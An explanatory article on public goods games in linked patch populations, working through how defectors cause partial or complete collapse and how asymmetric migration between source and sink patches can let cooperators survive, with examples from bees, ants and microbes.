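# Public goods games in linked populations: when migration saves cooperation from the tragedy of the commons

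## What is a public goods game, and what counts as partial or complete loss?

A public goods game is a model of a group whose members can each give up some of their own resources to produce something that all of them share. Economists run it in the laboratory with tokens and a common pot. Biologists use it to study organisms that make something their neighbours can use. Yeast cells, for example, produce an enzyme that breaks down sucrose, and nearby cells can live on the resulting sugars even if they made none of the enzyme. An individual that contributes is a cooperator, and one that uses the good without contributing is a defector. Defectors keep their resources, so natural selection within the group favours them, and the good may disappear. The ecologist Garrett Hardin popularised the name "the tragedy of the commons" for this kind of ruin in 1968. His example was a pasture that herders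 overgraze, and biologists later extended the term to goods that the group itself produces.

Species usually live in patches rather than as one well-mixed group. Patches are local populations whose members interact only with each other, though a few individuals move between them. A set of patches linked by migration is called a metapopulation. Whether migration can save cooperators depends on what threatens them within a patch, so we start with a single isolated patch.

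### The payoffs

In the linear version of the game, $G$ individuals form a group. Each cooperator contributes $c$ to a pot, and every member, defectors included, receives an equal share of $\alpha$ times the pot. If $k$ members cooperate, a defector earns $\alpha c k/G$ and a cooperator earns the same amount minus $c$.

Inside any one group, then, defectors are ahead by the full $c$. This overstates the temptation, because a cooperator gets a share of its own payment back. What counts for selection is how the two types do on average across all the groups in the patch. Bairagya and Chakraborty (2023), in *Hostility prevents the tragedy of the commons in metapopulation with asymmetric migration*, work out that average for groups that form at random in a large patch where a fraction $x$ of individuals cooperate:

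$$f_C = \frac{\alpha c (G-1)}{G}x + \frac{\alpha c}{G} - c, \qquad f_D = \frac{\alpha c (G-1)}{G}x$$

The term containing $x$ is what an individual receives from its $G-1$ partners, and it is the same for cooperators and defectors. A defector therefore earns $c(1-\alpha/G)$ more than a cooperator.

The game is a dilemma only if $\alpha$ lies between 1 and $G$. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) explains that cooperation benefits nobody if the multiplier is below 1, and that each payment returns more to the payer than it cost if the multiplier is above $G$. Between these values, defecting is the best choice whatever the others do, yet everyone would be better off if everyone paid.

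Bairagya and Chakraborty use $\alpha = 5$, $G = 6$ and $c = 1/4$. With these values, a contribution of 1/4 grows to 5/4, and each of the six members gets 5/24. The contributor has a net loss of 1/24, or about 0.042, while the other five members together gain 25/24, so a player who defects saves far less than the group loses. If all six contribute, each earns $c(\alpha - 1) = 1$. If nobody contributes, each earns 0.

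### The two-player version

Much of the theory uses a simpler game, the prisoner's dilemma, in which individuals meet in pairs. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get 0 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the defector gets $T$, which is more than 1, and the cooperator gets $S$, which is less than 0.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator earns | 1 | $S$ |
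| Defector earns | $T$ | 0 |

With random meetings, the average payoffs are $f_C = x + S(1-x)$ and $f_D = Tx$. Setting $S = -1/24$ and $T = 25/24$ makes them equal to the payoffs of the group game with the numbers above. They match because, as Hauert and McAvoy (2024) note in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, one linear public goods game in a group of $G$ in an unstructured population is equivalent to each member playing $G-1$ separate games with its partners.

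Not every prisoner's dilemma is equivalent to a linear public goods game. In a linear public goods game, $T - 1$ always equals $|S|$, so a defector has the same advantage whether its partners cooperate or defect. In a prisoner's dilemma, the two can differ. To represent an ant species with free-riding workers, Bairagya and Chakraborty choose $T = 1.5$ and $S = -0.01$, which gives a defector an advantage of 0.5 in a patch full of cooperators but only 0.01 in a patch full of defectors. In a single patch, this difference affects how fast the population changes but not the outcome, though it starts to matter once migrants die on arrival.

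### What happens to an isolated patch

To get from payoffs to populations, Bairagya and Chakraborty let each type grow at a rate equal to its payoff minus a death rate $\delta N$ that rises with crowding. Here $N = N_C + N_D$ is the total number of individuals, and a dot means change per unit of time:

$$\dot N_C = N_C\,(f_C - \delta N), \qquad \dot N_D = N_D\,(f_D - \delta N)$$

Without defectors, $f_C = 1$ and the patch's population grows until $\delta N = 1$. With $\delta = 0.0001$, it levels off at 10,000, roughly the size of a colony of these ants.

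Now add some defectors. Crowding kills both types at the same rate, so it cancels out of the competition between them, and the fraction of cooperators depends only on the payoff gap:

$$\dot x = -\,x(1-x)\,c\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{G}\right) = -\frac{x(1-x)}{24}$$

The right-hand side is negative whenever both types are present. Cooperators therefore lose ground at every patch size and in every mixture. Meanwhile each cooperator adds a net $c(\alpha - 1) = 1$ to the total payoff of the patch, which makes the average payoff simply $x$, and so

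$$\dot N = N\,(x - \delta N)$$

At any moment the patch can support about $10{,}000\,x$ individuals, and $x$ is on its way to zero.

Suppose the patch starts with 9,900 cooperators and 100 defectors. One unit of time is about how long a small, uncrowded group of cooperators takes to grow 2.7-fold. After about 110 units, the population has fallen to about 5,200, and half are defectors. After 220 units, about 300 individuals are left, three of them cooperators, and births have nearly stopped. Deaths from crowding continue but become rarer as the patch empties, so the decline slows. After another thousand units, about ten individuals remain.

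Strictly speaking these equations never reach zero. Bairagya and Chakraborty acknowledge this, and treat "extinction" as the approach to a population so small that chance takes over. Small numbers don't help the cooperators either. No individual can be its own partner, so in a finite patch a cooperator has slightly fewer cooperating partners than a defector has. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) gives the exact gap,

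$$c\left(1-\frac{\alpha(N-G)}{G(N-1)}\right)$$

This is 0.0418 in a patch of 10,000, which is very close to 1/24, but 0.136 in a patch of twelve, more than three times as large.

An equilibrium is a state in which the numbers of cooperators and defectors no longer change. It is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance, and unstable if a small disturbance grows. In the isolated patch, 10,000 cooperators are an unstable equilibrium, because the descendants of a single defector will spread. Extinction by way of an all-defector patch is stable, and adding a few cooperators to the dying patch only delays it. But a few cooperators in an empty patch, without defectors, would grow back to 10,000. This difference is the main reason to think that movement between patches could matter.

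A system is bistable when two different equilibria are stable, so that the starting numbers decide which one it reaches. The isolated patch is not bistable, and the reason lies partly in the assumption of linear returns. Real public goods seldom obey it. Hauert and McAvoy cite an earlier finding that nobody had reported a linear public good outside experiments on human behaviour, and they let the multiplier depend on the number of contributors instead. Imagine a group of six in which the multiplier falls from 8 for a lone contributor to 4 when everyone pays. It then pays to cooperate as long as no more than one of the five partners does, and the two types can persist side by side without any migration. If the multiplier rises from 2 to 6 instead, cooperating pays only when at least three partners cooperate, and the patch is bistable. The linear game is thus a hard case for cooperation and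 probably not a typical one. It does have the advantage that when migration rescues cooperators in it, the shape of the returns cannot be what saved them. (Games in which the size of the group itself changes with density raise separate questions, which belong with models of continuous space.)

### Degrees of loss

At worst, defectors drive a group extinct, but most groups that contain defectors survive. In *The tragedy of the commons in evolutionary biology*, Rankin, Bargum and Kokko (2007) classify the outcomes by how severe the damage is. In a complete loss, which they call a collapsing tragedy, free-riding destroys the shared good, and a population that depends on the good dies out. In a partial loss, or component tragedy, defectors reduce the good, but the decline stops before collapse. When there is no loss, or resolution, individuals still have conflicting interests, but the conflict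 does not harm the group.

Their example of complete loss is the Cape honeybee of South Africa. Workers of this subspecies can enter colonies of a neighbouring subspecies and produce daughters from unfertilised eggs. According to *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees*, the parasites don't forage, and the colony dwindles and dies. Neumann and Pirk (2019), in *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies*, report that such invasions have destroyed thousands of colonies a year since 1990, and that all the parasites in the invaded region descend from a single worker. Each colony ends much as the model patch does, but the colonies were not isolated. The defectors came from outside, and their offspring leave to parasitise other nests. Migration lets the defecting lineage survive the colonies it destroys, which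 is a reason not to assume that migration helps cooperators.

Laboratory cultures of the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* are a cleaner example. The bacterium forms spore-filled structures when it starves. Some strains make few spores alone but more than their share in mixed groups. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* describes experiments in which such strains spread quickly and sometimes caused population crashes and extinctions.

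The best numbers on partial loss come from *Melipona*, a genus of stingless bees. Queens and workers grow up in identical cells, and a female larva's own development determines which she becomes. A queen has a chance of inheriting a new swarm, but the colony needs very few queens and many workers. Ferreira, Alves and colleagues (2024), in *Toward greater realism in inclusive fitness models*, compiled data on 21 species and found that on average 9.65% of female larvae become queens. Workers kill most of these queens or chase them out soon after they emerge, and the colony is left with fewer workers. In their model of colony growth, the production of new swarms falls linearly as the share of queens rises, reaching zero at about 45%. At the observed share, a colony would lose roughly a fifth of its potential swarms.

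The colonies survive because the excess of queens is limited. Each extra queen leaves the colony with fewer workers, and the larvae are close relatives, so beyond a certain point a larva's own gain from becoming a queen no longer outweighs the harm to her kin. For the eight species with enough data, the model predicts that point at 9.97% on average, and the observed figure is 8.39%. An older model that assumed less harm to the colony predicted 18.5%. The newer model's agreement with the observed figure is good evidence that *Melipona* colonies suffer a partial loss and aren't simply keeping spare queens in reserve.

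The same conflict causes almost no loss in honeybees and most stingless bees other than *Melipona*. Their larvae would also gain from becoming queens, but they can't act on that interest because adult workers control how much food each larva gets, and queens need much more than workers do. Ferreira and colleagues estimate that an average of 0.07% of females in these species become queens, less than a hundredth of the share in *Melipona*.

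Field observations probably give a distorted picture of how common each outcome is. Rankin and colleagues note that complete losses are hard to observe because they tend to destroy the population a biologist would study. They also warn that some apparent cases of no loss may never have been dilemmas. A meerkat may be safer when it stands guard, for example, in which case guarding needs no special explanation.

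### Measuring the loss

Partial loss can only be defined relative to an undamaged state. Rankin and colleagues prefer to compare a group's success with that of a group whose members share the same interests and do what is best for the group. In the models here, that is a patch without defectors. Bairagya and Chakraborty measure the shared good, which for ants is the colony's workforce, by the number of cooperators. We can therefore measure loss in every case below by comparing the number of cooperators with the number there would be in a world without defectors.

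For the isolated patch, 10,000 cooperators means no loss, none means complete loss, and any number in between means partial loss. Total population is a poor substitute for this count because it includes defectors, who don't contribute. If the fraction of cooperators in the group game above were held at one half, the patch would settle at 5,000 individuals, half its undamaged size, but only 2,500 of them would be cooperators, three quarters fewer than in the undamaged patch.

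The imagined world without defectors has to match the real one in every other respect. If a tenth of all migrants die on the way in the real world, a tenth must also die in the imagined one. Otherwise we would attribute losses from travelling to defectors.

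## Can migration at equal rates save cooperation?

A few cooperators can refill an empty patch, but in large populations migration doesn't help cooperation if cooperators and defectors migrate at the same rate. The proof is short. Exceptions depend mostly on small population sizes and chance.

### The equations for two patches

Bairagya and Chakraborty start from the equations for an isolated patch and add movement. Cooperators leave their patch at rate $\mu_C$ and defectors at rate $\mu_D$, so $\mu_C = 0.01$ means that 1% of a patch's cooperators leave per unit of time. A fraction $h$ of migrants die on arrival. For patch 1,

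$$\dot N_{C,1} = N_{C,1}(f_{C,1} - \delta N_1) - \mu_C N_{C,1} + (1-h)\,\mu_C N_{C,2}$$

$$\dot N_{D,1} = N_{D,1}(f_{D,1} - \delta N_1) - \mu_D N_{D,1} + (1-h)\,\mu_D N_{D,2}$$

The three terms are growth within the patch, emigration, and the arrival of surviving migrants from patch 2. Swapping the labels 1 and 2 gives the equations for the other patch.

Crowding again cancels out of the competition between the types. The fraction of cooperators in patch 1 changes as

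$$\dot x_1 = -x_1(1-x_1)\left(f_{D,1}-f_{C,1}+\mu_C-\mu_D\right) + (1-h)\frac{N_2}{N_1}\Big[\mu_C x_2(1-x_1)-\mu_D x_1(1-x_2)\Big]$$

Now let both types migrate at the same rate $\mu$. The migration rates drop out of the first term, and the square bracket shrinks to $\mu(x_2 - x_1)$. Writing $\Delta_1$ for the defectors' payoff advantage $f_{D,1}-f_{C,1}$, we get

$$\dot x_1 = -\Delta_1\,x_1(1-x_1) + (1-h)\,\mu\,\frac{N_2}{N_1}\,(x_2-x_1)$$

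The first term is selection, which always lowers the fraction of cooperators. The second is migration, which moves the fraction towards that of the other patch. Deaths among migrants weaken this effect but can't reverse it.

### Why equal rates fail

If patch 1 has the higher fraction of cooperators, $x_2 - x_1$ is negative. Both terms are then negative, so the fraction in patch 1 falls at least as fast as it would in an isolated patch with the same mix.

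In patch 2 the terms have opposite signs, so the share of cooperators there may rise for a while. Suppose two patches of equal size have 99% cooperators in the first and 10% in the second, and 1% of individuals migrate per unit of time without any deaths. With the group game's advantage of 1/24, selection lowers the share of cooperators in patch 2 by about 0.4 percentage points per unit of time, while migration raises it by about 0.9. But migration lowers the share in patch 1 by the same 0.9 points, and selection lowers it slightly further.

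If patch 2 ever overtakes patch 1, the argument applies to patch 2 instead. If the fractions are equal, the migration term is zero and both fall. The higher of the two fractions therefore falls all the time. In the group game, the ratio of cooperators to defectors in the leading patch at least halves about every 17 units, which is the pace of decline in an isolated patch, and the outcome is again complete loss. (A patch of pure cooperators is no exception, because defectors arrive as soon as the other patch has any. It stays pure only if every migrant dies, and then it is really an isolated patch.)

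Bairagya and Chakraborty prove the failure differently. In an equilibrium with surviving cooperators, migration would have to replace the cooperators lost to selection in both patches. That requires $x_2 > x_1$ for the first patch and $x_1 > x_2$ for the second, which is impossible. This argument rules out such an equilibrium but not an endless cycle, while following the leading patch rules out both.

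Nothing in the argument depends on there being two patches. With any number of them,

$$\dot x_i = -\Delta_i\,x_i(1-x_i) + \sum_{j\neq i}(1-h_{ji})\,\mu_{ji}\,\frac{N_j}{N_i}\,(x_j-x_i)$$

where $\mu_{ji}$ is the migration rate from patch $j$ to patch $i$ and $h_{ji}$ the fraction of those migrants that die. In the patch with the most cooperators, no difference $x_j - x_i$ is positive, so that patch declines. Some patches may be rich and others poor, some links busy and others one-way, and individuals may leave crowded patches more readily. None of this matters, provided that both types use each link at the same rate and survive the journey equally well, that defectors can reach every patch, and that defectors out-earn cooperators in every patch by some minimum margin.

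Population genetics has a similar result. *A Survey on Migration-Selection Models in Population Genetics* (Bürger, 2013) presents a theorem by Nagylaki and Lou about variants of a gene whose effects on survival are fixed. If the variants rank in the same order in every patch, and the survival of individuals with two different variants falls between that of individuals with two copies of either, the best variant takes over everywhere as long as migration connects all the patches. The argument above also covers payoffs that change with the mix of types, as they do in a public goods game.

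### When defectors do not always earn more

One way around the proof is to give cooperators an advantage somewhere. In *Optimal migration promotes the outbreak of cooperation in heterogeneous populations*, Schweitzer and Behera (2012) have each pair play the prisoner's dilemma four times in a row. Cooperators play tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying their partner's previous move, so a defector can exploit each of them only once. On an isolated island, tit for tat takes over if at least about 20% of individuals start with it, and dies out otherwise.

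Equal migration can then carry cooperation from one island to others. With six islands, one all tit-for-tat players and five all defectors, cooperation spread everywhere if between 7% and 15.5% of each island's population moved per generation. When only 40% of the first island played tit for tat, the upper limit fell to 9.5%, and when fewer than 32% did, no migration rate worked. Too little migration leaves tit-for-tat players short of the 20% they need on the other islands, while too much brings in enough defectors to push the first island below its own threshold. With eight islands, a single cooperative island could no longer convert the rest.

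Migration here spreads a strategy that could already win in its own population, rather than rescuing one that loses everywhere. The group game with rising returns, in which cooperating has a higher payoff than defecting once enough partners cooperate, has a similar threshold and might behave in much the same way. Payoffs can also favour cooperators where low population density makes groups smaller, and in continuous space this can let them survive in irregular patterns at equal migration rates.

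### How the overall share can rise while every patch declines

The other way to avoid the proof's conclusion keeps the defectors' advantage in every patch but makes the patches small. It relies on Simpson's paradox. The overall share of cooperators is an average weighted by patch size, so if patches with many cooperators grow faster, the overall share can rise even though the share in every patch falls.

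Here is an invented example with two patches, each founded by ten individuals:

| | Founders | After growth | Share of cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 8 cooperators, 2 defectors | 80 cooperators, 24 defectors | 80% → 77% |
| Patch B | 2 cooperators, 8 defectors | 4 cooperators, 24 defectors | 20% → 14% |
| Both together | 10 cooperators, 10 defectors | 84 cooperators, 48 defectors | 50% → 64% |

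Defectors multiply faster than cooperators in both patches, twelvefold against tenfold in A and threefold against twofold in B. But A has much more of the shared good and ends up almost four times as large as B. *Coexistence and cooperation in structured habitats* separates the change in the overall share of cooperators into two parts. The average change within patches lowers the share by 4.4 percentage points. The covariance between a patch's share of cooperators and its relative size, which measures how far larger patches are also more cooperative, raises it by 18.0 points, for a net gain of 13.6.

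This is consistent with the proof. The overall share of cooperators is an average across the patches, so it can't exceed the share in patch A, which is the highest and has fallen. Once A fills up and stops growing, only the losses inside the patches remain. In a simulation in *How to measure group selection in real-world populations* (2012), the effect peaked after 14 generations, and then the overall share of cooperators began to fall.

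For a lasting gain, something has to keep creating patches with a higher proportion of cooperators than the patches their founders came from. Chance can do this if there are few founders. If groups of ten are drawn at random from a large population that is half cooperators, about one group in eighteen will have eight or more cooperators. In groups of two, a quarter will have no defectors. With a thousand founders, nearly every group will be close to half cooperators. The differential equations leave out this chance variation because they assume that migrants from a mixed patch always have the same proportion of cooperators as the patch itself.

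Melbinger, Cremer and Frey (2015), in *The Emergence of Cooperation from a Single Mutant during Microbial Life-Cycles*, built a model around such founding events. A mixed population splits at random into small groups, the groups grow separately, and then all of them merge and split again. Everybody moves in every round, whatever their type. Let $n$ be the average number of founders, $b$ the boost that a group of pure cooperators gets to its growth rate, and $q$ the fraction of its growth rate that a cooperator gives up. At the start of a growth phase, the overall share $x$ of cooperators rises if

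$$\frac{b}{n} > q\,(1+bx)$$

The left side comes from the differences between groups, which shrink as the number of founders grows. The right side is the loss within groups. With their values of $b = 10$ and $q = 0.1$, cooperators gain at first in groups of fewer than 100 if they are very rare, but only in groups of fewer than 17 if they make up half the population.

The outcome also depends on how long the groups stay apart before they merge. Growth slows as the groups fill up, but cooperators keep losing share to defectors within mixed groups. In groups with five founders on average, the two types coexisted when the groups merged after 4 units of time (a small group of defectors grows about 2.7-fold in one unit). When the groups stayed apart for 20 units, defectors took over nearly every mixed group, and cooperators survived almost only in groups founded without defectors. Cooperators could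 still take over the whole population, but only if their starting share was high enough.

Small patches alone are not enough to save cooperation. Moawad, Abbara and Bitbol (2023), in *Evolution of cooperation in deme-structured populations on graphs*, studied patches of about 18 individuals, linked in rings, stars and other layouts, with cooperators and defectors migrating at the same rate. With five patches, or 90 individuals, the probability that a single cooperator's descendants eventually replaced all the defectors was always below 1 in 90, the probability for a newcomer with no advantage or disadvantage. Patches sometimes became all-cooperator by chance. But in this model a patch's size hardly depends on who lives in it, so a patch of cooperators sends out no more migrants than a patch of defectors, and the covariance that drives Simpson's paradox is missing. Moawad and colleagues point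 out that cooperation could benefit if more successful patches contributed more.

Kaiping, Sluckin and Cox (2015), in *Structured populations facilitate cooperation in policed Public Goods Games*, kept the patches at a fixed size of ten but made the spread of each type depend on its payoff. Occasionally, two individuals from anywhere in the metapopulation compared payoffs, and the one with the lower payoff was more likely to be replaced by a copy of the other. Cooperation increased at moderate rates of exchange and declined at high ones. However, the model also included frequent mutation and a third type that punished defectors. These punishers became much more common than ordinary cooperators, so the result is weak evidence that cooperators could persist without them.

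Experimental evidence is mixed too. According to *Evolution-proof inhibitors of public good cooperation*, researchers have produced Simpson's paradox in artificial groups of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* with few founders. Others looked for it in small colonies of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that releases iron-gathering molecules as a shared good, but did not find it.

### Collapse and recolonisation

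The groups still have to stay small. The life cycle keeps them small in Melbinger's model, but Waite, Cannistra and Shou (2015) suspected, in *Defectors Can Create Conditions That Rescue Cooperation*, that defectors could keep them small by destroying the populations they exploit.

The simulation modeled microbes in 144 locations. Cooperators release a resource that every cell needs to grow, while defectors only consume it. Defectors reproduce faster and die more slowly whatever the resource level. Each location started with 100,000 cells, split equally between the two types, and could hold at most about a million. All cells migrated at the same rate, each to a location picked at random. Cooperators also mutated into defectors at a rate of $10^{-7}$ per hour, and defectors never mutated back. Unlike the differential equations, the simulation tracked individual births, deaths, mutations and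 moves, so a type could disappear completely from a location.

Without migration, cooperators died out in all 131 runs. With a migration rate of $10^{-7}$ per hour, they survived in 15 of 133 runs (11%). Rates below $10^{-9}$ gave much the same result as no migration, and rates above $10^{-5}$ gave much the same result as a single well-mixed population.

The rescues began with the collapse. Defectors increased, the resource ran out, and after about 200 hours most metapopulations were extinct. In nearly every location the last cooperator died before the last defector, but when only a few cells are left, the order depends partly on luck. In one run, defectors disappeared first in one of 144 locations. If one cooperator and two defectors are left and both defectors die, the fraction of cooperators jumps from a third to one, which the proof for large populations doesn't account for.

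The surviving cooperators then multiplied, but a full location of a million cells produces a new defector by mutation about every ten hours, and the defectors eventually cause the location to collapse again. Isolated locations therefore always failed in the end, even those that had lost every defector. To survive, cooperators had to colonise other locations before their own collapsed.

By then the defectors had emptied most of the other locations. Both types migrated at the same rate, but a lone cooperator that arrived in an empty location founded a growing population 41% of the time, while a lone defector never did because it had nothing to live on.

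The migration rate had to be low enough to preserve this advantage and high enough to make use of it. At $10^{-7}$ per hour, at most one cell leaves a full location every ten hours. At $10^{-9}$, at most one leaves every thousand hours, so cooperators have little chance of leaving in time. At $10^{-5}$, up to ten leave every hour, so cooperators rarely have a new location to themselves for long, and the differences between locations disappear.

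In the metapopulations that survived, the numbers of cooperators and defectors kept rising and falling as cooperators colonised new locations and defectors followed. *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations* reports similar cycles in a simpler model. In that model, defectors shrink the population until some of its temporary groups contain only cooperators. Those cooperators then multiply and restore the population, until defectors spread again.

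Cooperators also did better when locations collapsed at different times, because they then had somewhere to go. Oddly, when half the locations were empty at the start, cooperators survived more often if the other half held a mix of cooperators and defectors than if it held only cooperators. Pure cooperators filled all the locations at about the same time, mutation then produced defectors everywhere at about the same time, and the locations collapsed together. With defectors present from the start, cooperators reached some empty locations first and defectors reached others first, so the collapses were spread out. When every location was occupied at the start, pure cooperators did better than the mixture, because the mixed locations collapsed in step while mutation produced defectors at different times in the pure ones.

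A second kind of mutation could also help. Waite and colleagues added mutant cells that grew better than the others when the resource was scarce. More metapopulations survived when they added one such cooperator and one such defector per location, but not when they added ten or a hundred of each. The mutants took over as the ordinary cells starved, and with just one of each type, the mutant defector was almost certain to die out before the mutant cooperator in at least one of the 144 locations.

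The 11% depends heavily on how much the cooperators produced. When Waite and colleagues halved the resource each cooperator released, cooperators survived much more often, probably because there was less for defectors to exploit. When they cut it to an eighth, a single cooperator could no longer start a population in an empty location, and no metapopulation survived at any migration rate.

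## What changes when defectors migrate more and every migrant survives?

Suppose defectors leave their patch more often than cooperators do, and every migrant survives the journey ($h = 0$). Each patch loses defectors but also receives those that leave the other patch, so defectors' faster migration helps cooperation only if the patches differ in their numbers of cooperators and defectors.

### Why nothing changes while the patches are alike

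In a homogeneous state, all patches have the same numbers of cooperators and defectors. If two patches each have 9,900 cooperators and 100 defectors, as many defectors arrive in each patch as leave it, however fast they move. In the equation for defectors in patch 1, the migration terms $-\mu_D N_{D,1} + \mu_D N_{D,2}$ cancel when $N_{D,1} = N_{D,2}$, and the terms for cooperators cancel in the same way. Both patches then follow the equations for an isolated patch, so they stay identical and collapse as an isolated patch would.

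When every migrant survives, Bairagya and Chakraborty find only two homogeneous equilibria, full cooperation and extinction, the same two as in an isolated patch. Full cooperation is still unstable and extinction still stable, whatever the migration rates.

The result is different if cooperators and defectors can stably coexist in an isolated patch, which they cannot do in the linear game. *Diffusion-induced instabilities promote cooperation in eco-evolutionary networks* (Roy, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) starts from such a mixture and shows that if defectors migrate much faster than cooperators, the state in which every patch is the same can become unstable, so that small differences between patches grow.

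### A source and a sink

When every migrant survives the move, migration doesn't change the total number of defectors. That total can hold steady only if defector deaths exceed births in one place and births exceed deaths in another.

Ecologists call these two kinds of place sources and sinks. Schreiber and Kelton (2005), in *Sink habitats can alter ecological outcomes for competing species*, define a source as a place where births exceed deaths and more individuals leave than arrive. In a sink, deaths exceed births, and the population persists only because immigrants keep coming. *Sources, Sinks, and Population Regulation* (1988) describes how surplus births in productive habitats can maintain populations in poor ones.

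The two patches here are equally good, whereas in most ecological examples they differ in, for instance, food or climate. The difference here comes from the cooperators. A patch with enough of them produces a surplus of individuals, while a patch of pure defectors has no shared good, so deaths outnumber births.

Bairagya and Chakraborty use an example to explain how migration can save cooperation. Patch 1 starts with more cooperators and more defectors than patch 2, so more individuals of both types leave patch 1 than arrive there. If defectors move much faster than cooperators, patch 1 loses mostly defectors, and this loss can cancel the defectors' payoff advantage. Patch 2 fills up with defectors but still has a few cooperators as long as some arrive from patch 1.

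The patches are interchangeable, so each surviving state has a mirror image in which the source and sink are swapped. Extinction also remains stable, so the system is bistable. The surviving states require defectors to migrate at a rate far above $10^{-2}$, the order of magnitude that Bairagya and Chakraborty take from observations of the ants.

The need for fast migration is unusual. Kang and Lanchier (2010), in *Expansion or extinction*, studied a single species that dies out when its density falls below a threshold. There too, two identical patches can settle into unequal states, with either one nearly full and the other nearly empty. But this happens only when migration is weak, because stronger migration evens out the patches until both are full or both are empty. In the public goods game, cooperators maintain the difference between the patches, so only their migration has to be weak.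 Defectors can migrate at any rate without making the source and the sink equally productive.

### How many cooperators survive

Bairagya and Chakraborty find the unequal states numerically, but a limiting case can be solved by hand. In this case, cooperators never move, and defectors move so fast that both patches always have the same number of defectors, $N_D$.

At equilibrium, only one patch can contain cooperators. Where cooperators hold steady, their payoff just offsets deaths from crowding, so $f_C = \delta N$. Defectors in the same patch face the same crowding but earn more, so they multiply. If both patches had cooperators, defectors would multiply in both and their total would grow.

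So let the source contain a fraction $x$ of cooperators, and the sink none. In the source, defectors grow at a rate equal to their payoff advantage, $\Delta = f_D - f_C$. In the sink they earn nothing and die at the rate $\delta N_D$. Since each patch has the same number of defectors, growth and death cancel when the two rates are equal:

$$\Delta = \delta N_D = (1-x)\,\delta N = (1-x)\,f_C$$

Here $N$ is the total population of the source. If $S$ is close to zero, then $f_C = x$ and $\Delta = (T-1)x$. Dividing both sides by $x$ gives $T - 1 = 1 - x$, or

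$$x = 2 - T$$

Cooperators survive only if $T$ is below 2. At higher values, defectors multiply in the source faster than they can die in the sink, whatever the mix in the source.

With the ant payoffs from the first section, $T = 1.5$ and $S = -0.01$, the condition becomes a quadratic equation,

$$1.01x^2 - 0.53x + 0.02 = 0$$

with solutions near 0.484 and 0.041. The first is a stable equilibrium. The source has about 2,300 cooperators and 2,500 defectors, and the sink has another 2,500 defectors. In each unit of time, about 610 more defectors leave the source than return to it, and the same number die in the sink.

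Without defectors, the two patches together would support 20,000 cooperators, assuming cooperators have reached both, which takes only a little migration. The loss is therefore about 88%.

The second solution is unstable and marks the threshold between survival and extinction. It has about 13 cooperators in the source and 300 defectors in each patch, so cooperators make up about 4.1% of the source. The threshold varies with the starting population because crowding matters too, but a source with far fewer cooperators than this collapses. The threshold exists because $S$ is negative. When cooperators are rare, they meet defectors almost every time, and the small loss from each meeting outweighs what they gain from each other. The same loss lowers the highest $T$ at which cooperators can survive from 2 to about 1.75.

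The total number of cooperators at the start does not reliably predict the outcome. If one patch starts with 9,900 cooperators and 100 defectors and the other is empty, half of the defectors move to the empty patch at once, and the source eventually settles at about 2,300 cooperators. If the second patch also starts with 9,900 cooperators and 100 defectors, there are twice as many cooperators, but both populations die out because the patches are alike and neither is a sink.

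In the group game from the first section, where a defector's advantage is always 1/24, the same calculation gives a much better result. The source has 9,100 cooperators, about 96% of its population. That is close to the most this arrangement can achieve, because the second patch's 10,000 places must remain without cooperators.

### How fast defectors have to move

Real defectors do not spread out instantly. If they leave at a finite rate $\mu_D$, they build up in the source, and the sink gets fewer of them. At equilibrium, the surplus of defectors born in the source equals the net flow to the sink, and so does the number that die there:

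$$\Delta\,N_{D,1} = \mu_D\,(N_{D,1} - N_{D,2}) = \delta N_{D,2}^2$$

The first equality gives $N_{D,2}/N_{D,1} = 1 - \Delta/\mu_D$. The migration rate must therefore be higher than $\Delta$, the rate at which defectors multiply in the source. Putting this ratio into the second equality, and using $\delta N_{D,1} = (1-x)f_C$ as before, gives

$$(1-x)\,f_C\left(1-\frac{\Delta}{\mu_D}\right)^2 = \Delta$$

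This is the earlier condition with an extra factor, which is close to 1 when defectors move very fast and shrinks as they slow down. The equation has a solution only if $\mu_D$ is above about 0.38 with the ant payoffs, or above 1/14 (about 0.07) in the group game. Both thresholds are well above $10^{-2}$.

Here is how many cooperators survive at different rates, out of the 20,000 there would be without defectors. Cooperators still do not move.

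| Migration rate of defectors | Ant payoffs ($T = 1.5$, $S = -0.01$) | Group game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | none | none |
| 0.1 | none | 7,300 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 8,900 |
| 1 | 690 | 9,000 |
| Unlimited | 2,300 | 9,100 |

With the ant payoffs, as few as 100 cooperators may survive just above the limit, and a population that small could easily disappear by chance. The group game doesn't have this problem, because about 2,600 cooperators survive at a rate just above 1/14, and the number rises quickly from there.

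The two games differ so much because defectors have a much larger advantage in a patch with many cooperators under the ant payoffs. Their advantage there is up to 0.5, twelve times as large as in the group game, so they multiply quickly in the patch from which defectors have to disappear.

Cooperators also have to migrate rarely, if at all. If defectors again spread out instantly with the ant payoffs, but cooperators leave at a rate of 0.01, the fraction of cooperators in the source falls from 0.484 to about 0.33, and the number in both patches together falls from 2,300 to about 1,100. If cooperators leave at a rate above about 0.012, the surviving state disappears.

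So little movement can have this large an effect partly because most cooperators who leave the source die in the sink, and partly because their contributions help defectors survive there. Even when only 2% of individuals in the sink are cooperators, defectors get a payoff of about 0.03, which offsets roughly a sixth of their deaths from crowding. A sink therefore works best when it has no cooperators for defectors to exploit.

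The outcome therefore depends on the size of the two migration rates as well as their ratio. When defectors migrate a thousand times as often as cooperators, the cooperators cannot survive if the rates are 0.01 and 0.00001, roughly those of the ants. With the same payoffs, cooperators would have a chance if the rates were 1 and 0.001.

### Adding more sinks

A source surrounded by several sinks can get rid of more defectors. Let there be $M$ patches, with cooperators in only one of them, and let defectors again spread out evenly. There are now $M-1$ sinks in which they die, so the balance becomes

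$$\Delta = (M-1)(1-x)\,f_C$$

and, with $S$ close to zero,

$$x = 1 - \frac{T-1}{M-1}$$

With $T = 1.5$, cooperators make up 50% of the source with two patches, 75% with three and 87.5% with five. Cooperators can also withstand a greater temptation to defect, because the condition $T < 2$ becomes $T < M$.

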